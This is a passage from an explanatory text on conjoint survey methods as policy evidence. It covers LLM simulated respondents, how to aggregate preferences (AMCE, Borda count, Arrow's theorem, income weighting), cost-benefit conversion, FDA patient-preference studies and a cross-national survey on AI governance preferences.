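Results also depended on the model. Differences between models were often larger than sampling error, while changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, usually mattered much less. Hung and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jamie Cummins that found a similar problem outside conjoint research, where different settings led to significantly different conclusions. They also cite Madden's 2025 warning that no single simulated human is likely to suit every purpose. A city could not tell which model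 to trust without surveying its residents, which would remove most of the savings.

The test may overstate how well the models would perform on a new policy, because they could have learned the published findings during training. Hung and colleagues deliberately avoided the most advanced models because of cost and speed. Stronger models might do better, but researchers would still have to show this for the particular result they want to use.

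Hung and colleagues think simulated respondents could be used to try out a survey before paying for human ones. The city could, for example, use them to get rough priors for an efficient design. Wrong priors would make the estimates less precise, but the estimates would still come from residents' answers.

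## Combining many people's preferences

Even if every resident answered carefully and truthfully, the council would still have to combine several hundred sets of preferences into one decision. There is no neutral way to do this, and the first choice about how to combine them comes before the survey begins.

### Whom to ask

A low-emission zone affects people who live inside it, people elsewhere in the city who help to pay for it, and commuters who drive in from outside. With invented figures, they might view a strict plan like this:

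| Group | People | Support for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Residents inside the zone | 150,000 | 70% |
| Residents elsewhere in the city | 450,000 | 50% |
| Commuters from outside the city | 300,000 | 30% |

If the council surveys only the city's residents, 55% support the plan. If it includes commuters, support falls to 47%. Both figures could be accurate, so the council can't use a statistical test to choose between them. It has to decide whose views should count, and people could claim a say because they vote in the city, pay for the zone, breathe its air or drive through it.

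Health researchers face a similar choice. Patients know what an illness and its treatment are like, but they often pay only part of the cost and have an interest in more spending on their own disease. Taxpayers bear the cost and may fall ill later, but they have to imagine the illness. Patients therefore seem better placed to judge which side effects are tolerable, while the general public seems better placed to judge how to divide a budget between diseases. Many questions fall between these two kinds. The Swiss survey on coordinated care covered people aged 50 and over, although younger people also pay insurance premiums. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) covers job applicants, and employers might weigh the same procedures quite differently.

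The proportions within a sample also matter. Suppose the city interviews 200 people inside the zone and 200 elsewhere, to get a reasonably precise estimate for each group. Pooling the answers would put support at 60%, because people inside the zone make up half the sample but only a quarter of residents. Weighting their answers by 0.5 and the others' by 1.5 brings the figure back to 55%.

### Why utilities are hard to compare between people

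The simplest way to combine people's preferences is to average their coefficients. This can mislead, because coefficients reflect how consistently people answer as well as how strongly they feel. Suppose three residents have coefficients of 3, −1 and −1 for the exemption. The average is +0.33, so the exemption seems worthwhile. But if the first resident's coefficient is 3 only because they answer three times as consistently as the others, the coefficients on a common noise scale are 1, −1 and −1, and the average is −0.33.

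Repeated tasks can help correct for differences in how consistently people choose, but they do not provide a common unit of wellbeing. Suppose two residents always choose the option they value most. One gains 4 units of utility from the exemption, 2 from more avoided admissions and 1 from a lower cost, while the other gains 400, 200 and 100. They would make the same choice in every task, so their choices could never show that the second resident has a hundred times as much at stake.

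An analyst who averages utilities therefore has to assume that some amount is the same for everyone:

| Common unit | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Noise in the answers, as in an ordinary logit model | A unit of noise represents the same amount of wellbeing for everyone |
| The gap between each person's best and worst plan | The choice between those two plans matters equally to everyone |
| One euro | An extra euro matters equally to everyone |

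All three can be unfair to someone. The second, for example, gives a retired resident without a car as much influence as a courier whose job depends on the exemption.

### When the average and the majority disagree

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) averages choices, with each respondent's choices counting equally, so it does not require utilities. It can still be positive for a feature that most people oppose.

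Suppose three voters compare plans with three attributes, each with two levels: the exemption (yes or no), avoided admissions (100 or 300) and yearly cost (€20 or €100). For each task, a computer draws both plans at random. The first voter wants the exemption and always decides on it first. The other two oppose it but compare admissions first and cost second, and consider the exemption only if the plans tie on both. All three pick at random between identical plans.

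For the first voter, a plan with the exemption meets a plan without it half the time and always wins. In the other half, both plans have the exemption, and each wins half the time on average:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

By the same reasoning, the first voter chooses plans without the exemption 25% of the time, so their individual AMCE is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5.

For the other two voters, the exemption matters only when the plans tie on both admissions and cost, which happens in a quarter of tasks (0.5 × 0.5). In those tasks, a plan with the exemption loses whenever its rival lacks it and wins half the time against an identical plan, so it wins 25% overall. A plan without the exemption wins the other 75%. In the remaining three-quarters of tasks, either kind of plan wins half the time. The overall rates are

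with the exemption: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375

without the exemption: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5625

Each opponent has an individual AMCE of −0.125. The average for all three voters is (0.5 − 0.125 − 0.125) / 3, or about +0.08, although two of the three oppose the exemption.

In 2022, the political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik pointed out that a positive AMCE does not mean that most people prefer the attribute, because the measure combines the direction of preferences with their intensity. They also proved that, when every profile is equally likely, the AMCE works like the *Borda count*, a voting method that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

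In the example, the first voter's four plans with the exemption score 7, 6, 5 and 4 points, and the four without it score 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the exemption raises the average by 4. For each opponent, the plans without the exemption score 7, 5, 3 and 1, and those with it score 6, 4, 2 and 0, so the exemption lowers the average by 1. Dividing these differences by the number of plans (eight) gives the same +0.5 and −0.125.

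"Intensity" has a narrow meaning here. The first voter's larger effect shows only that the exemption outranks the other attributes in the survey for that voter. It does not show that the first voter would gain more from an exemption than the others would lose, and it changes when the survey changes:

| Other attributes that vary | First voter | Each opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
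| Admissions | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Admissions and cost | +0.50 | −0.125 | +0.08 |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. Each added attribute gives the opponents another reason to overlook the exemption, so the researcher can reverse the sign of the average just by adding attributes to the profiles.

#### The defence of the AMCE

In a 2023 reply, Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion that the AMCE is uninformative. They showed that, whatever form voters' preferences take, the AMCE equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected vote share, as long as the respondents and profiles resemble the election's voters and candidates. In the example, a plan with the exemption gets 54% of the votes on average against a randomly drawn rival, and a plan without it gets 46%.

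They see the influence of intensity as an advantage. Most voters are right-handed and might, all else equal, prefer a right-handed candidate, but hardly anyone would vote on that basis. Counting how many people prefer each level would therefore make handedness look far more important than it is. They also warn against interpreting the AMCE as the effect on a candidate's chance of winning.

Two of the three voters oppose the exemption and have identical preferences, so they decide every majority vote. Adding the exemption raises a plan's expected vote share by 8 points but lowers its chance of winning from 56.25% to 43.75%.

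Both sides agree on what the AMCE measures, so they mostly disagree about which question researchers want to answer. Bansak and his co-authors reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87% studied vote shares or individual votes. Ganter's *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) draws the opposite lesson from a review of 61 articles that used forced-choice conjoint experiments. It found that 52 of the articles asked about preferences, nine had mixed aims, and none asked only how a selection process would turn out, yet almost all of them used the AMCE or something derived from it. The two reviews are compatible because the first covered voting research in general and the second covered conjoint experiments on any subject.

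For a council, the critics have the stronger case. An average vote share against random opponents is useful to a party that wants as many votes as possible across many districts. But a council usually has to choose between a few known plans. The AMCE doesn't show which plan would win or how many residents object to it, and these matter more for that choice.

A dozen choice tasks are rarely enough to classify each resident reliably, so a council that wants to know how many residents favour the exemption could ask them directly whether they would favour it, all else being equal.

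#### Majorities can mislead too

Counting majorities attribute by attribute is also problematic because different people can make up the majority on each attribute. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that a single majority is guaranteed only when there is one issue with two options.

Suppose the council is considering three changes, and each of three residents likes two of them but dislikes the third more than they like the other two combined (+1, +1 and −3). If each resident dislikes a different change, every change has a majority of two to one, but all three residents would rather have no changes than the full package. The average utility of each change is −0.33, so deciding by average utility would reject all three changes, which is a better result here than following the majorities, provided that the residents' units are comparable.

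### Head-to-head win rates

Part of Ganter's objection is that tasks in which both profiles have the same level of the attribute pull the AMCE towards zero. Ganter shows that, when all levels are equally likely, these tasks limit the AMCE to 1 − 1/L for an attribute with L levels. The first voter's +0.5 is therefore the highest possible value for a two-level attribute, while a four-level attribute could reach 0.75. This makes it hard to compare attributes with different numbers of levels.

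Ganter's alternative, the *average component preference*, leaves out tasks in which both profiles have the same level. It is the rate at which profiles with one level beat profiles with a different level, minus 50%. In 2024, Abramson and colleagues proposed a more specific measure, the *average feature choice probability*, which is the rate at which one particular level beats another.

The distinction matters once an attribute has three or more levels. Suppose the city offers a full exemption, a partial one or none. Plans with the full exemption win 45% of their contests against plans with the partial one, and 80% against plans with none. Plans with the partial exemption win 60% against plans with none. If the three levels are equally common, the marginal means are

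full: (0.50 + 0.45 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.583

partial: (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.550

The full exemption's AMCE is 3 points higher than the partial exemption's, although the full exemption loses to the partial one head to head. It leads only because it does better against plans with no exemption. If the council has already ruled those plans out, the head-to-head rate is the one to use.

In real data, the AMCE and the margin in direct contests can differ greatly in size even when they have the same sign. The marginaleffects software guide *Conjoint experiments* analyses an American survey in which respondents chose between immigrants whose English was at one of four levels. The AMCE of speaking broken rather than fluent English was −7 points. In direct contests with fluent speakers, immigrants with broken English won only 41% of the time, 18 or 19 points behind.

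The average and the majority can still conflict when head-to-head rates are used. When a plan with the exemption is compared with one without it, the first of the three voters always chooses the plan with the exemption, and each of the two opponents chooses it 37.5% of the time. That plan's average win rate is 58%, even though two of the three voters oppose the exemption.

Coppock and colleagues' reanalysis of candidate experiments is the largest collection of head-to-head results, covering almost 2.2 million pairs of hypothetical candidates. Political attributes, such as party and policy positions, affected choices much more than race, gender, age or religion. Experience and education usually fell in between. Respondents tended to choose a candidate who shared their politics over one who shared their demographic traits.

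For each type of match-up, Coppock and colleagues report the average win rate and how much it varies between studies. In an earlier analysis by Coppock and Blyth (2024), Black women beat white men in 51.7% of contests, and Black men beat white men in 52.3%. No single study found a win rate for Black candidates significantly below 50%. These results are good evidence against a large average penalty for Black candidates in such surveys, but respondents who strongly favour Black candidates could offset others who reject them.

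### What Arrow's theorem implies

Perhaps a better rule could combine rankings without these problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to what any such rule can do. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn every possible collection of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. No rule can do this and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
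- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is Arrow's version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it concerns the group's ranking, unlike the logit property of the same name.
- No individual is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but does not always produce a consistent ranking:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
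|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict zone | Lenient zone | No zone |
| 2 | Lenient zone | No zone | Strict zone |
| 3 | No zone | Strict zone | Lenient zone |

The strict zone beats the lenient one by two votes to one, the lenient zone beats no zone, and no zone beats the strict zone. Whichever option the council adopts, two residents would prefer one of the others. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, but it violates the independence condition. The AMCE also violates this condition, which is why its sign could change when the survey included more attributes.

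Some collections of rankings produce no cycle, and the theorem does not show that group decisions are arbitrary. Majority voting works when there are only two options. It also works when the options fit on a single line and each resident always prefers those closer to their own ideal. The third resident breaks this pattern by ranking the lenient zone, the middle option, last. If nobody ranked the middle option last, an odd number of residents could never produce a cycle. But plans with several attributes seldom fit on one line, so a council cannot count on this pattern.

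The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more information than rankings. If utilities were comparable between people, the council could add them up and rank the plans by their totals. Part-worths from a choice experiment are cardinal utilities, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utilities do not avoid the theorem's result unless they are comparable between people, so the analyst has to supply that comparison. Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range, from worst plan to best, makes the numbers look comparable. However, it again violates the independence condition, because a new plan at either extreme can rescale someone's utilities and change the overall order of the existing plans.

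### Willingness to pay and income

Economists often use money as the common unit and add up each person's willingness to pay (WTP) for an improvement. An extra euro usually matters less to someone with a high income. If its value is inversely proportional to income, a household on €80,000 will pay €40 for the same gain in wellbeing that a household on €20,000 will pay €10 for. Adding up WTP therefore gives richer people more influence.

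Suppose the city has equal numbers of these two kinds of household. Each poorer household would pay €15 to keep the exemption, and each richer one would pay €40 to drop it. Unweighted, dropping it wins easily. *Income weighting* multiplies each household's WTP by

(average income / household income)^η

Here η describes how quickly the value of an extra euro falls as income rises. The average income is €50,000, which gives these results:

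| η | Weight for poorer households | Weight for richer households | Weighted value of keeping the exemption | Weighted value of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | €15 | €40 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 | €24 | €32 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.63 | €38 | €25 |

The recommendation changes when η exceeds about 0.71. The council cannot infer the right value from residents' survey choices, because that value depends on comparing wellbeing between people. It should at least check whether the recommendation changes within a plausible range of η. Weighting does not change any household's own trade-offs, so it matters only when richer and poorer households want different things.

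Defenders of unweighted sums argue that the winners could compensate the losers. If each richer household paid a poorer one €20, both would be better off without the exemption. This is a good argument for dropping the exemption if the city actually makes the transfer, but otherwise the poorer households lose something they value.

Estimating a single cost coefficient for everyone does not avoid the problem. Suppose both groups value a benefit at 0.6 units of utility, and the cost coefficient is −0.04 for the poorer group and −0.01 for the richer group. The poorer group would pay €15 and the richer group €60, an average of €37.50. Dividing 0.6 by the average size of the cost coefficient, 0.025, gives only €24. Income weighting with η = 1 would produce the same €24, so an analyst can apply income weights without meaning to.

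Measuring benefits in avoided admissions instead of euros would also weight people unequally. People who care little about admissions would have more influence, because they would give up more avoided admissions in exchange for any other benefit.

### When to report groups separately

A single average is adequate when the main groups want roughly the same thing, or when their differences would not change which plan ranks first. If the groups disagree about the direction of an effect, or if one of them bears most of the cost, the council needs to see their results side by side. In the three-voter example, separate figures of +0.5 and −0.125 describe the conflict much better than an average of +0.08.

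In a 2024 synthesis of candidate experiments by van Oosten, Mügge and van der Pas, a candidate's race had an average effect close to zero, but minority respondents favoured candidates of their own race by 7.9 percentage points. Coppock and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger collection of experiments. A party that looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that race makes no difference to voters.

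Researchers should normally choose the groups before they see the results and measure the relevant characteristics before the choice tasks, so that the tasks cannot affect them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this approach in a survey of 14,239 people, each of whom compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. It reports marginal means for each group, which do not depend on an arbitrary reference level. For attitudes measured on a seven-point scale, it compares people who scored 1–3 with those who scored 5–7, omitting those at the midpoint. This makes the contrast clearer, but a council could not estimate overall support from these two groups alone because they exclude part of the population.

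When researchers don't know in advance which groups matter, they can use software to look for them. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022), Max Goplerud, Kosuke Imai and Nicole Pashley sort respondents into clusters with similar patterns of choice and calculate separate AMCEs for each cluster. In *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten calculate effects for each respondent. They argue that researchers can settle many of the questions in the AMCE dispute only with individual-level data.

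Small groups limit how far a city can break down its results. If 40 of its 400 respondents are low-income drivers, the standard errors for that group will be about three times as large as for the whole sample. An apparent difference between these drivers and everyone else could easily be due to chance, and the lack of a significant difference would not show that they agree. If the exemption depends on these drivers' views, the city should interview more of them from the start and then weight the overall results to match the population.

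## From estimates to policy advice

A coefficient of 0.6 is not meaningful to a council by itself, because its size depends partly on how noisy the answers were. Analysts therefore convert coefficients into quantities that a decision-maker can compare with a budget, a ballot or the results of a clinical trial. The arithmetic is easy, but each conversion adds assumptions.

### Willingness to pay and net value

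The low-emission example used these invented coefficients:

V = 0.004 × admissions avoided + 0.6 × exemption − 0.02 × cost

As before, dividing by the size of the cost coefficient turns utility into money, so the exemption is worth €30 per household per year (0.6 / 0.02) and 100 avoided admissions €20 (0.4 / 0.02). Adding up a plan's benefits and subtracting its cost gives its *net value*, here compared with a status quo of zero utility:

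| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided admissions (300 or 100) | €60 | €20 |
| Exemption | none | €30 |
| Yearly cost | −€60 | −€20 |
| Net value | €0 | €30 |

The average resident would be €30 a year better off with plan B than without a zone, and indifferent between plan A and no zone.

Setting the status quo at zero assumes that residents care about nothing except the three attributes. If the survey offers "no zone" as an answer, the analyst can estimate its utility instead. In the earlier example of forced choices, "no zone" had a utility of 1, perhaps because residents disliked the idea of a charge. With that value, plan B is worth −€20 and plan A −€50. Plan B is worth €30 more than plan A whether the status quo is set at 0 or 1, so the analyst can rank the two plans more safely than conclude that either is better than having no zone.

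These amounts also need a margin of error. Suppose the standard errors are 0.15 for the exemption's coefficient and 0.004 for the cost coefficient, and the two estimates are uncorrelated. Their relative errors are 25% and 20%, which combine to 32% (the square root of 0.25² + 0.20²). The standard error of the €30 is then about €10, and a simple 95% interval runs from €11 to €49. A more exact method for ratios gives €14 to €57. This interval extends further above €30 than below it because dividing by a smaller cost coefficient produces a much larger amount. If the cost coefficient could plausibly be near zero, willingness to pay could be extremely large.

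### Entry into cost-benefit analysis

The costs in the survey were hypothetical levels, so a cost-benefit analysis replaces them with what each plan would really cost. Suppose the city has 250,000 households and its engineers have priced three plans:

| Plan | Value per household | Total value per year | Actual cost per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, with exemption (like B) | €50 | €12.5m | €9m | €3.5m |
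| Strict, no exemption (like A) | €60 | €15m | €10m | €5m |
| Strict, with exemption | €90 | €22.5m | €16m | €6.5m |

The strict plan with an exemption has the largest net benefit. The strict plan without one has the best ratio of value to cost (1.5). Choosing it on that basis would be a mistake if the city can afford either plan, because adding the exemption costs another €6m and is worth €7.5m to residents.

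However, the ranking would change if the stated values were 32% too high, as in the Quebec tree-planting experiment. The net benefits would fall to about €0.5m, €1.4m and €1.0m, and the strict plan without an exemption would come first. Every euro also has equal weight in the totals, so an analyst who wants to apply income weights has to do it at this stage.

Analysts can easily count the same benefit twice. Residents who value avoided hospital admissions may already be thinking of the money hospitals would save, and in that case adding those savings separately would inflate the total. A charge that drivers pay to the city moves money from one group to another, and only the cost of running the scheme uses up resources.

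The council can check the estimate by calculating the value it implies for each avoided admission. If 250,000 households would each pay €20 to avoid a total of 100 admissions, together they value avoiding each one at €50,000. The council can compare this figure with other estimates of what avoiding an illness is worth. If it is many times higher, residents may have been responding to the idea of clean air and ignoring the number of admissions avoided.

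### Predicted support and uptake

A council facing a referendum needs to predict vote shares. With the utility of the status quo set to zero, the logit formula predicts that 65% of residents would choose plan B over no zone and 50% would choose plan A over no zone. Unlike net value, these shares depend on the noise in the survey answers. Residents may take more or less care in a polling booth than in a survey, so the forecast requires an assumption about how carefully they will vote.

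Analysts can *calibrate* a forecast against real behaviour. Suppose a scheme like plan B wins 55% of the vote in a neighbouring city. The log odds of 55% are 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the predicted 65%, so the analyst subtracts 0.4 from the utility of every zone plan. Predicted support for plan A then falls from 50% to 40%. This correction assumes that the survey overstated the appeal of all zones equally and that the two cities are alike.

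To value a new option, such as a park-and-ride service, analysts take the logarithm of the sum of exp V over all the available options, then divide the change in this figure when the option is added by the size of the cost coefficient. If a commuter's present journey has a utility of 0 and the new service has 0.6, adding the service is worth ln(1 + 1.82) / 0.02, or about €52 a year. But adding a copy of the present journey would appear to be worth €35 (ln 2 / 0.02). This absurd result comes from assuming that the errors are independent, the same assumption that inflated support for the duplicate plan in the earlier example.

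### Maximum acceptable risk

Patients choosing a treatment often give up safety instead of money. The *maximum acceptable risk* is the increase in risk that exactly cancels out a treatment's benefits. Suppose that, in a survey about weight-loss devices, each percentage point of body weight lost adds 0.1 to utility, each extra death per 1,000 patients subtracts 0.4, and having an operation subtracts 0.6. For an implant that removes 10% of body weight, the maximum acceptable risk is

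(10 × 0.1 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 1 death per 1,000 patients

The same coefficients give the *minimum acceptable benefit*. For an implant that kills one patient in 2,000, it is (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.1, or 8% of body weight.

An average can hide differences between patients that matter to a regulator. Suppose a device's benefit adds 0.4 to each patient's utility, but half of patients subtract 0.2 for each death per 1,000 and half subtract 0.8. The first group would accept up to two deaths per 1,000, and the second only 0.5. A device with a risk of one death per 1,000 would therefore suit only the first group. If doctors can identify the patients for whom the benefits outweigh the risks, the regulator can approve the device only for them.

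A treatment's benefits are usually uncertain as well. *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments* deals with this for epilepsy drugs by combining preference weights from a choice experiment with outcome rates from a clinical trial. The sum of each weight multiplied by its rate is the drug's expected utility. With invented figures, let stopping seizures be worth 2 and depression −1.5:

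| | Seizures stop | Depression | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 50% | 14% | 0.79 |
| Drug 2 | 45% | 4% | 0.84 |

Drug 2 ranks higher even though it stops fewer seizures. The rates come from the trial and the weights from the patients, so a critic can dispute either one separately.

### Searching for the best package

Reports of conjoint experiments usually list the effect of each attribute, and a council might assemble its plan from the most popular level of each. This can fail when attributes interact. Suppose residents choose the four kinds of plan at these rates, averaged over the plans they compete with:

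| | No exemption | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient zone | 34% | 56% |
| Strict zone | 58% | 52% |

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is +8 points for the exemption and +10 points for strictness. A plan with both has 52% support, but the strict zone without an exemption has 58%.

*MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (Jerzak, Chandra and Hazra, 2026) proposes a method that searches for whole packages. The method first fits a model of respondents' choices that includes interactions between attributes. It then picks a probability for each level of each attribute, so that packages drawn with those probabilities win as often as possible against a fixed mix of opponents. It picks probabilities rather than a single best package because a survey with many attributes has far more possible packages than respondents, so the data cannot reliably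 identify the best one. A penalty keeps the probabilities close to those in the original survey, where the evidence is strongest.

In the example, let s be the probability of a strict zone and e the probability of an exemption. Expected support is

0.34 + 0.24s + 0.22e − 0.28se

Without a penalty, the best answer is s = 1 and e = 0, the strict zone with no exemption. Subtracting a penalty of 0.2 × [(s − 0.5)² + (e − 0.5)²] changes the best answer to s = 0.72 and e = 0.55, with expected support of only 52%. The penalty protects against overconfidence in noisy estimates, but here it removes nearly all the gain over picking the levels with positive AMCEs.

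The method also draws each attribute independently. The two most popular plans in the table are the strict zone without an exemption and the lenient zone with one. Any independent mixture that produces both will sometimes produce the other two, including the least popular plan. Jerzak and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction makes the result an approximation, but they accept it because readers can see at a glance how much weight each level receives.

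The method needs random assignment and a model that captures the important interactions. In simulations with interactions, the method did better than a rule that picked the level with the highest AMCE for each attribute. When the true preferences had a more complicated shape, a neural network could reduce the errors, but its confidence intervals were less reliable.

For elections, Jerzak and colleagues let two parties choose their candidates' profiles at the same time, each trying to beat the other. They applied this version to the American candidate experiment that de la Cuesta and colleagues had also reanalysed. The predicted vote shares fell within the range of presidential elections since 1976, whereas optimising against random opponents gave shares outside it. Falling within that range is a fairly easy test, since two parties that respond well to each other tend to split the vote more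 evenly. A council seldom faces such an opponent, so it would do better to list the plans it could legally adopt and afford, then predict support for each one.

### The obesity device

The FDA first considered patient preference evidence in an approval decision in January 2015, according to RTI's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*. The evidence came from a study that staff at RTI, a research institute, developed with FDA researchers. RTI therefore has an interest in presenting the study as important, but the FDA also describes the study as part of its assessment.

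The researchers surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. As the FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016) explains, respondents came from an online panel designed to represent the US population. The researchers sampled people across the range of BMI so that estimates would be precise for heavier and lighter patients alike, and tested the questionnaire in face-to-face interviews. The choice experiment described devices by these attributes:

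| Type | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Benefits | Amount of weight lost, how long the loss lasts, improvement in related illnesses |
| Risks | Death, side effects, hospital stays |
| Other features | Type of operation, restrictions on diet |

Many respondents would accept the risks of a surgically implanted device if they lost enough weight. The researchers grouped respondents by risk tolerance and estimated how many would prefer a device to the status quo. They also built a tool that calculates the smallest acceptable weight loss for a given set of risks, or the largest acceptable risk of death for a given weight loss. For a device with a 0.01% risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of total body weight and keep it off for five years.

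The FDA-approved Maestro system sends electrical pulses through implanted leads to block signals in the vagus nerve, which helps control appetite and digestion. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, which reproduces the FDA's approval summary, describes a trial of 239 patients, two-thirds of whom received the treatment and one-third a sham version. After a year, the treated group had lost 24.4% of its excess weight, compared with 15.9% in the sham group. The difference was statistically significant but fell short of the trial's target of more than 10 percentage points. The trial also missed its other main effectiveness target. It met its safety target, as serious complications related to the device or the procedure affected 3.7% of treated patients, against a limit of 15%, and nobody died.

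The trial left open whether a smaller weight loss could still justify an operation, and the preference study addressed that question. However, the two sets of results match only partly. For someone with a BMI of 42, losing 24.4% of excess weight, counted from a BMI of 25, means losing about 10% of total weight. Risk-tolerant patients wanted a loss of that size, but they wanted it to last five years, and the trial's main result covered only one. The advantage over the sham treatment was also only about 3% of total weight.

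The risk of death is even harder to match. If none of about 160 treated patients dies, the true risk could still be as high as 1.9% (roughly 3 / 160). The survey could show that patients would accept a risk of 0.01%, but the trial was far too small to establish that the device's risk was that low.

The FDA says in its training module *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle* that it considered the study in its benefit-risk assessment. This does not establish whether the agency would have rejected the device without the study. The study probably made approval easier to defend, because it gave evidence that some patients wanted a device with modest benefits. It did not lower the legal standard, and the FDA stated in 2016 that preference evidence does not change its review standards.

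### What the FDA now recommends

On 30 March 2026 the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance on preference studies, which concentrated on the decision to approve a device. The FDA's notice *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) extends the scope to earlier stages, such as the design of clinical trials, and to later ones, such as enforcement. It also covers devices that reach the market because they are similar to an existing one. Submitting a study remains voluntary, and the guidance does not bind the FDA or manufacturers.

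*A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes limits on how researchers choose attributes for choice experiments. The FDA may give little weight to a study that leaves out an important benefit or risk, or whose attributes do not match what the clinical trial measures. Researchers should also exclude attributes that are irrelevant to the FDA's decision, including cost.

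Leaving out cost makes sense for an agency that judges safety and effectiveness. A patient who accepts a riskier device because it is cheap has not shown that its medical benefits outweigh its risks. But respondents may guess at a missing price, so the survey should tell them that every device would cost them the same. A council making a budget decision needs to know willingness to pay, which a study can estimate only if it includes a cost attribute.

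The second limit is on extrapolation beyond the levels in the study, which the guidance says is "generally not considered a valid practice". The plans in the low-emission survey avoided 100 or 300 admissions. The formula gives a value of €100 a year for avoiding 500, but no residents' answers support that figure, and residents may care less about each further admission avoided. If the largest risk people would accept is above the highest risk in a survey, the researcher can report only that it exceeds that level.

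The rule also affects the net values calculated earlier, because the comparison with no zone starts from zero avoided admissions, which is below the lowest level in the survey. If the first 100 avoided admissions were worth €40 instead of €20, both plans would gain €20 in net value, and the €30 difference between them would stay the same. A council that wants to compare its plans with the status quo therefore needs to include the status quo in the survey.

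### Europe, and how often studies change decisions

European medicines regulators have been slower to use these studies. *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, published in 2019, reports that regulators in the European Union said companies seldom submitted them and agencies had no systematic way of considering them, though agencies could consider them case by case. Several of these regulators thought preferences could influence a final decision only through the weighing of benefits and risks. American regulators in the same research named several decisions, mainly about medical devices, in which preferences had played a part.

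The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has since moved closer to the American position. *Designing a Patient Preference Study on Subcutaneous Medical Devices* reports that the EMA has issued an opinion endorsing the recommendations of PREFER, a large research project on patient preferences. The recommendations advise researchers to consult regulators while they are still designing the study. Regulators are also working on shared international standards through *ICH's General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a guideline from the body that harmonises drug regulation. The EMA published comments on it in June 2026, in *Overview of comments received*. Agreement on methods should make studies easier to submit, but it does not oblige any agency to follow them.

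The best evidence that preference studies affect decisions comes from individual cases. The FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* gives several:

| Device | What the preference study contributed |
|---|---|
| Home dialysis machine | Some patients would accept the risks of dialysis without a helper, which informed the decision to allow it |
| Ear tubes for children | The study helped design the clinical trial |
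| Pump for fluid in the abdomen | Patients would tolerate greater risks than doctors had observed in practice |

The dialysis case has the clearest link to a decision. According to Hogan Lovells, 142 patients took part in a threshold study, and the FDA then allowed a use that had previously required a caregiver. In the ear-tube case, parents' preferences determined the trial's main measure of effectiveness before anyone saw the results.

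The FDA chose these examples, and an agency that promotes preference studies is unlikely to feature the ones it ignored. The FDA reports that manufacturers now submit more studies than in 2016, but this does not show that the studies have a larger effect on its decisions. Hogan Lovells describes the agency's record of relying on such evidence as limited. To estimate how often preferences change outcomes, researchers would need every submission, including those for rejected devices, and some record of what reviewers had concluded before they read the preference study.

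### Are governments regulating AI against citizens' wishes?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* goes further than most studies in turning survey results into political advice. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three attributes: whether it would strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

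Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also favoured governments and international rules, but by margins only about a quarter as large. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand", with the American approach furthest from what people want and the European Union's closest.

#### How strong the preferences are

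Only four-sevenths of tasks paired a safety proposal with an innovation proposal, so a gap of 12 points means that respondents chose the safety proposal in about 60% of those tasks. If the three effects simply add up, the most popular combination (safety, governments and international rules) would beat the least popular (innovation, firms and national rules) by about 66% to 34%. That is a clear majority, but about a third of respondents would still choose the approach that the study presents as furthest from public opinion.

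People also chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, giving it a lead of 11.6 points over the second, almost as large as the lead of safety over innovation. This suggests that many choices were careless or close to indifferent. The habit does not favour safety, because each level appeared equally often in both positions. If 11.6% of answers went to the first proposal whatever it contained, safety's lead in the remaining answers would be nearly 14 points.

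About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Excluding them made the estimated preferences slightly stronger, so inattention probably did not create the result.

#### Whose wishes count

The pooled results hide important differences between countries:

| Country | Objective | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Governments | National |
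| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
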